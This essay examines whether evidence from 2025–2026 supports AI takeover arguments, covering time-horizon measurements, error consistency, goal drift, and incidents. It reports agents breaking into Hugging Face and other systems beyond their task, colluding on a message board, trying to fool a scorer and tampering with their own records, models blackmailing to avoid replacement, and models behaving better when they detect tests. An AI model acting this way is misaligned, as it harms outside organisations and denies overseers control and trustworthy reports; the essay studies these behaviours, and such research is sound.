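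Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. The people it timed were also new to each problem. Kwa and colleagues found that on some of METR's own software jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio applied more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an experienced employee between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

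The writer Ramez Naam thinks the resulting gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the two companies. Naam compares the 80% horizons on this work with METR-style horizons that others have extrapolated from models' scores on a broad benchmark index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap may come from converting benchmark scores into horizons.

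If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would mostly mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Kwa and colleagues found evidence against this when they rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. However, that was in early 2025, and a program could score even the messier tasks.

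### What a long horizon can't reveal

A longer horizon is good evidence of agentic planning, which is one part of Carlsmith's argument. An agent that can debug a complex program for the equivalent of a working day seems to qualify as an agentic planner in his sense. In this respect, the agents of late 2026 are very different from the chatbots of 2023. The evidence about persistent goal pursuit is much weaker, because METR's runs end when the task ends.

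If the scoring program checked only the new database after a migration, an agent that kept a hidden copy of the records would get the same time horizon as one that stopped when the migration was done. METR starts each run separately, so it would not see whether an aim carried over from one job to the next. It also gives the agent instructions every time, so the results can't show whether the agent would start anything without being asked.

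The tasks also don't test what an agent does when someone changes the instructions halfway through, so an agent that would drop a task as soon as its user cancelled it can have the same time horizon as one that would try to prevent the cancellation. A success rate also combines failures with quite different causes. One agent may make a different mistake on every attempt (high error-incoherence), while another consistently pursues the wrong result.

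METR treats whether AI systems are likely to take catastrophic actions as a separate question from what they are capable of. Its progress report describes early work on "propensity" evaluations, which would test the former. The main difficulty is that models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. They may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, so an agent's time horizon might be longer than METR measured.

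## Do AI systems pursue goals consistently as their tasks get longer?

An agent that keeps failing at a database migration may have learned the wrong goal, or it may just be making mistakes. If it deletes the same inconvenient records every time, the wrong goal is a reasonable guess. If it deletes records once, swaps two columns the next time and then forgets the billing table, these failures probably serve no goal. Takeover arguments depend on an AI that pursues the wrong goal consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are, and predicted that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal.

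### Splitting error into two parts

The method comes from statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. For squared error:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

An error-incoherence of 0% means the model makes the same error every time, and 100% means its errors have no consistent part. Statisticians usually estimate the consistent and inconsistent parts of the error by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and usually gave it every question at least 30 times.

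Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug 30 times, and a program that checks the fix passes 24 of the attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error is 0.20. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, which is 80%. For a single check, it always equals the pass rate, because if the pass rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Over many such checks, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that has just failed a check would pass it on another try.

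A high figure can therefore be good news, as two invented models show.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Model B, averaging seven attempts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |

Model B scores far higher on incoherence than Model A, mainly because its consistent error is only one eighth as large. The two models' variance is almost the same.

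### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and answered safety questions, such as how they felt about being disconnected.

In all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

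This is the paper's strongest result, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, because an agent that gets confused early may run for longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the increase as noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance on both easy and hard questions, but on the hardest ones their variance fell more slowly than their bias.

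Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias again fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the smaller networks probably missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming at something else. Measuring bias on a test like this can't distinguish between those two explanations.

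In one example relevant to self-preservation, Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers in nearly every sample. The researchers picked this question because its variance was among the highest, and a model's answers about shutdown may not match its actions. Still, a model with a firm goal of staying on, and no reason to hide it, would presumably answer more consistently.

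### Does this predict accidents instead of takeovers?

The best argument that the paper bears on takeover risk comes from a commenter on the critical essay. A very capable AI with the wrong objective would know which action best serves that objective and should usually take it, so its failures should look alike. If failures instead become more random on harder tasks, that is some evidence against the worry that competence will carry over to new situations better than good goals do. But the commenter considered the paper only "extremely weak evidence" that far stronger systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming.

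Error-incoherence describes how a model's errors divide between variance and bias, not how large they are. The essay imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but almost never wrong. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a better situation, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time.

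That reply assumes that inconsistent errors on set questions indicate inconsistent aims. A student can make different mistakes in every chemistry exam and still be determined to become a doctor. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could have high variance.

The essay also objects that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers. The researcher answered that a schemer would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true when the schemer acts on its aim. But a schemer that wanted to pass a science test would answer as well as it could, and its remaining errors would be honest mistakes, so we would learn nothing about its aim from the test.

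When Hägele and colleagues combined E answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in proportion to 1/E and its bias stayed the same. The third row of the table above applies this to Model B. They note that an agent often can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't undo them and start again. But several copies could compare plans before any of them acts, so a team of agents may be much more consistent than one.

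The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the test questions had right answers and they believed the training objectives matched those answers. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. The forecast of accidents therefore holds only if training aimed at the right outcome, which is one of the things that people who fear takeover doubt.

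Both sides made small concessions. The critic wrote that coherence rose with model size in almost every experiment, then softened the claim after a commenter objected. One of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another researcher apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

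That defence would be stronger with evidence from newer models, since Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025 and agents' time horizons are far longer now. Knowing why the errors varied would also help. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly. Researchers could repeat the key information just before the decision, or give the agent a way to ask for more. Failures that persisted despite both changes would be the most likely to reflect bad values. The essay predicts that few would persist, but it reports no data.

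### Do agents keep the goal they were given?

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at the same question, whereas experiments on goal drift follow a single agent to see whether it abandons its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and each company's shares served only one of these goals. The agent then received emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch goals.

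The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure to drift from it. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Also telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in every model.

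In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profits temporarily, as a means to cutting emissions later. This tests for an early sign that a system is coming to treat money or power as its real goal, which readers of Omohundro and Bostrom might fear. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission shares even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and at worst was slightly slow to sell the shares it already held.

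The models that drifted may have been copying patterns in their history rather than adopting profit as a goal. Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause, because most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, the models most prone to drift also had the most trouble returning to their task. This suggests that they were copying earlier patterns, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

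Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued the drift, or recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the fund experiments, though most models recovered well in a second setting, a hospital queue. Such handovers matter for long projects in which agents continue each other's work.

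Menon and colleagues also ran a test close to the one Soares's argument calls for, by reversing an agent's instruction halfway through. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they edited its prompt to say that the goal was to minimise emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, but Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting. Its leftover aim therefore seems more like a habit than a goal it would defend.

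Drift sometimes has a consistent direction, though. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across 12 consecutive requests, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. Under one rule, GPT-5 mini had to skip a security check to save time. By the ninth request, it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from a rule protecting users' privacy.

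GPT-5 mini looks inconsistent if we compare it only with its instructions, but more consistent if we suppose that it learned to value security in training and that the comments gave it reasons to act on that value. Most people would welcome this value, but the example shows how an aim that isn't in the prompt can affect many runs in the same direction, and takeover arguments depend on such an aim. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety or privacy, so we don't know how widely the pattern holds.

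Researchers have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures and describes them as early and not standardised.

### How hard do agents try?

An agent can remember its goal perfectly well and still do a half-hearted job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

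Goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimate R* by testing each necessary skill separately. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a slightly inaccurate measuring tool. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the agent measures well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 75%. A less skilled agent could score 100% with a shorter tower if it fully used its abilities.

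Of eight models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after one measurement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and that order mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a collapsed tower. Prompting the agent to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

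Agents in 2026 still had some trouble pursuing goals consistently through longer tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from a software project. Claude Code and Codex completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of the nine in each condition that asked for 100. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 tasks and found that sustaining productive work and preserving progress were a large part of the difficulty.

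In all these tests, the agent is told its goal. Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in simple mazes, some of which contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of these runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. This could look like a goal of collecting keys, but the model may only have associated keys with progress in such games. The researchers argue that we also need to look inside models. They could recover a rough map of the maze from this model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the exit, but this does not establish what the model's goal was.

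### How consistent would a takeover plan have to be?

Humans are inconsistent agents, but they have a lot of power. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people often sabotage themselves, yet humans still control the fate of gorillas. How inconsistent an AI could be and still succeed depends on whether its mistakes cancel out or ruin its plan.

Suppose copies of a model make 10,000 separate decisions, each of which gives AI agents slightly more or slightly less access to a company's systems. If 55% of the decisions give more access, the net result is 1,000 steps towards AI control. If the decisions were unbiased, the total would usually fall within about 200 steps of zero. If each decision is scored as +1 or −1 and the intended average is zero, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.99, so the error-incoherence (the share of the error that comes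 from variance) is 99%. A weak preference can therefore have a large effect even if each decision looks almost random, provided that the gains add up and nobody reverses them.

A secret plan leaves much less room for error. If the plan takes 1,000 steps and any slip would expose it, an agent that slips on 1% of steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing. To have an even chance, the agent could slip on only about 0.07% of steps. It would also have to keep the same aim through summaries, handovers and changes of instruction, and any copies it relied on would have to share that aim.

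None of these experiments measures that kind of consistency. The drift studies show that some agents can keep pursuing an assigned goal through several dozen steps of a simulation, and Everitt and colleagues measure effort towards a goal given in the prompt. Arike and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to goals a model acquires in training. The coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues comes closest, because the value that influenced GPT-5 mini wasn't in its instructions, but it didn't test whether the same value affected unrelated tasks.

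The weak lean would be especially easy to miss. With 30 samples of one decision, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so researchers couldn't distinguish a 55% tendency from an even split. They would need about 400 samples for the difference to reach two standard errors. They could also sample many different decisions, if they already knew what to look for.

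## When AI agents break rules, are they seeking power?

The studies of goal drift measured how well agents keep to an assigned goal. In several incidents in 2026, agents couldn't reach such a goal by permitted means. Some broke into other companies' computer systems, and some looked for passwords or money along the way. This counts as power-seeking, but it isn't enough for the takeover arguments, which concern agents that want power beyond a single task.

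### Three grades of rule-breaking

A test with three grades helps to separate these cases. The database migration provides an example of each.

| Grade | What the agent does | In the migration | If the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Finishes the task by forbidden means | Deletes the records that cause the crash | It has nothing left to pursue |
| Power for the task | Gains access or resources because they help with the task | Uses an administrator's password to open the billing records | It loses interest in the password |
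| Lasting power | Wants access or resources that outlast the task | Keeps the password for later use | It tries to hold on to the password |

An agent that takes a password only to finish a migration behaves the same way as one that wants to keep the password for good, until the job is done, cancelled or hopeless. So to distinguish seeking power for a task from seeking lasting power, we need to know what the agent does when it no longer needs the access, which is much better evidence than the amount of damage it did.

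### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

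The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, because the flaw can't be used in the intended way. The designers had not meant to include impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

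The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a place where the others could read its messages and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also examine how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using one.

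One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents subdivided. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

On July 10, another agent obtained working logins for Hugging Face. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and they eventually reached private databases and code. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part. Early on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Over the whole period the investigators studied, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

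### What did the agents want?

Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to one agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
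| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

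On this evidence, the agents sought power in the attack mostly to complete the task. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines running the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection. An agent that wanted a foothold in Hugging Face for its own sake would have had good reason to keep going.

The 66 agents interested in shared infrastructure or credentials are harder to classify. Some may have had a particular use in mind, but agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. One reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. This resembles Bostrom's point that resources are worth having because they help with so many goals. The access was also useful to agents that hadn't started yet, and some agents passed on their knowledge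 as their runs were ending. So the group could accumulate lasting power even if each member only wanted to pass a test. By July 13, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the investigators couldn't tell whether they used it.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such concerns rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use, and first asked the message board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face logins vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. It's odd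 to object to a polite email during a large break-in, but a pure maximiser would not have objected to the email or the break-in.

No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer.

These findings have important limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. They also couldn't run the internal model themselves, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

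### Agents that took risks for each other

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it couldn't play chess if it were off. By contrast, some of the agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their own results, so that others could learn from what happened.

One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own result was already worthless and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent considered the budget it would lose, decided that fairness required it to go ahead, and apparently did so. A different agent, which had a very large budget left, asked whether a sacrifice would forfeit its chance. It agreed after concluding that its chance might be close to zero anyway.

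Many of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own results by seeing the flag too early. Their sacrifices may therefore have required very little concern for others. Suppose an agent has a probability q of passing its own task, and gives up that chance to run an experiment. With probability s, the experiment lets N other agents pass. If the agent values another's success at a fraction w of its own, it should volunteer when:

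w × s × N > q

Suppose N is 300 and s is 1%. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer if w is above about 0.7%, and an agent with a 50% chance only if w is above about 17%. These numbers are invented, but at least one agent made a similar calculation. It had proposed a risky experiment, then cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of spoiling its result.

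In the classic picture, a lone maximiser wouldn't have even a small w unless its goal already included the success of others. The behaviour doesn't fit a passive tool either, since no user had asked the agents to help one another. Training may explain some of it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. This helpfulness made the group more dangerous, because the agents didn't seem to leave the work to others, and together they probably got further than any of them could have alone.

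### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A longer assessment in September added a fourth case. Anthropic had also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as severe.

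All four incidents happened during hacking exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that each model was working alone and trying to complete the exercise it had been given.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5 and followed Omohundro's logic closely. The model planned to publish a harmful software package that its target might install. Publishing it required an account, which required an email address. The model thought it needed a phone number to get the address, and money to get the number, so it tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. It eventually published the package without them. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies checking new software. The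 model used a login leaked by one of these systems to enter a real database. Money was five steps removed from the flag, and the model seems to have sought it only as a means of getting the flag.

In the other cases, the models first lost or failed to beat their intended targets.

- An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, decided that the real internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
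- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It knew the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and changed user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a third party's system.

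An agent that repeatedly tries to quit doesn't seem to want power for its own sake. Anthropic's experiments provide similar evidence for the other three models. The researchers went back to particular points in the transcripts, changed what the model had been told, and let it continue many times.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | An unmistakable statement that a system was real | It never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
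| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% of runs stopped at once, but only 40% did if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | Every run quit within four turns of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Action against the real company fell from 69% of runs to none |

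If these models had wanted lasting access, permission to stop should have made little difference. The experiments therefore favour the explanation that the models sought power to complete the task, although the evidence comes from edited transcripts with simulated results.

The incidents also show that an agent without lasting goals can do a lot of harm if it wants only to finish its task and its reasoning is biased towards whatever lets it continue. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Strong hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't change what it did. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had this bias, and withdrew the suggestion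 it made in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

Anthropic was assessing its own products. It has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

### How common is this?

Five incidents, one of them very large, are too few to show how often agents behave this way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

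These figures don't measure how often agents break rules, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. The overreach scale also doesn't match the three grades. An agent that uses an administrator's stolen password could get the same score whether or not it keeps the password afterwards. So the collection is good evidence that agents from several companies cheat and exceed their authority, but it provides little evidence about lasting power.

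METR gathered the first of these cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

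An agent that starts a rogue deployment may not be seeking lasting power. In METR's analysis, having a motive means only that an agent might attempt harmful actions, and it might do so just to finish a difficult job. METR also acknowledges weaknesses in its arrangement with the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

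Anthropic did measure rates in simulations, though in deliberately tempting situations. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The models would therefore probably take such actions less often in ordinary use.

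### Were the blackmail experiments contrived?

People had made a similar objection to the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model with another and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

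In one version, the model had a goal that its replacement would not share. Blackmail could then be a way of seeking power for the task, since it would protect the model's ability to pursue that goal. But for many models, the threat of replacement was enough to prompt blackmail even without a conflict over goals. This looks more like seeking lasting power, since the model would be trying to stay in place for its own sake.

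Critics objected that the researchers had written a story with an obvious next step, since the model had a secret, a deadline and few other ways to influence events. If chatbots work as Shanahan and colleagues described, the model may simply have continued the story as a thriller writer would. The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. But if the critics were right, models should blackmail more when they think the scenario is a test. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's statement about what it believes is imperfect evidence, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, but the difference is large and the opposite of what the critics' explanation implies.

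The 2026 incidents are harder to dismiss as contrived. METR excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour from its collection, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was testing whether its agents would attack outsiders. The circumstances were still unusual, because the agents had been told to hack something and some had no honest way to succeed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, in Anthropic's tests of ordinary software and data tasks that couldn't be finished within the permitted boundaries, Mythos 5 tried to cross those boundaries in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

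### Halfway to takeover, or reward hacking at scale?

Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal assessment a few days after the report came out that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that its code would pass, or opened a file of answers. In this attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them, with more ambition and deception. Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company.

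Others see the same events as reward hacking at scale. The agents were trying to get a passing score, many of them couldn't get one honestly, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them at once. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own four incidents, which it considers serious but not a new kind of misalignment.

Both descriptions seem accurate, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure how close the incident came to takeover. The agents cooperated far more, and acted on a much larger scale, than an agent that edits a test file, but most of them wanted little more than such an agent does. If takeover requires agents that want lasting power, the incident was only slightly closer to takeover in that respect.

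But Cotra's concern doesn't require each agent to want lasting power. As long as companies keep launching agents with tasks they can't finish honestly, some agent will always have a use for stolen access. Through the message board, one group of agents could pass that access, and the knowledge of how to use it, to the next. Wijk and colleagues saw signs that a later group rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted some of its practices. This is a reason to take the halfway estimate seriously, though the estimate is one person's impression and isn't based on an agreed scale.

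Giving the agents permission to quit could provide better evidence. When Anthropic's internal research model was allowed to abandon a task as soon as its target disappeared, it quit every time. If OpenAI's agents also stopped and left the stolen access alone, that would favour the view that this was reward hacking, whereas if they kept collecting access for the group, that would favour Cotra's view. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run this experiment on the internal model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

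The records from after July 13 would help too, since the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued beyond that date. Investigators could check whether agents used their administrator access for particular tasks or mainly to get more access. It would also help to know whether agents with solvable tasks behave the same way. All or nearly all of the agents in the attack had been given ExploitGym tasks, so we can't tell from the incident whether agents would form such a group while doing ordinary work.

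It also matters how training led to the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose. Anthropic has started by building a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs.

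This supports the reward-hacking explanation, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a model rewarded in training for cheating on tests went on to attack an outside company. If removing flawed tasks from training also stops this behaviour in unrelated jobs, developers have a fairly ordinary problem to fix. If agents continue to gather access in jobs they could finish honestly, the reward-hacking explanation will be much harder to defend.

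## Does instrumental convergence hold for agents with mixed or short-term goals?

In most of the 2026 incidents, agents seem to have sought access or money because it would help them finish a task. Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected this of an agent with a single goal. But a deployed agent may have several goals, such as finishing the task, following the rules and leaving other people's property alone, and many of its tasks end within days.

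Suppose the agent moving the customer records does have goals. It wants the records in the new database by Friday, but training has also made it averse to using passwords nobody gave it and to interfering with people who want to stop it. Would it still seek power, and if so, how much?

### Why people don't rob banks

Bostrom infers that many agents will pursue certain things because those things help with many goals. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

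A takeover argument needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Agents can seek some power without going this far. Most people pursue some money, but few would seriously harm others to get it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. This is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

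An administrator's password would help the agent finish the migration by Friday, whatever its scruples. If those scruples are strong enough, it won't use the password. Even if it does, it has no reason to take over the company's other systems unless it wants something that would justify the effort.

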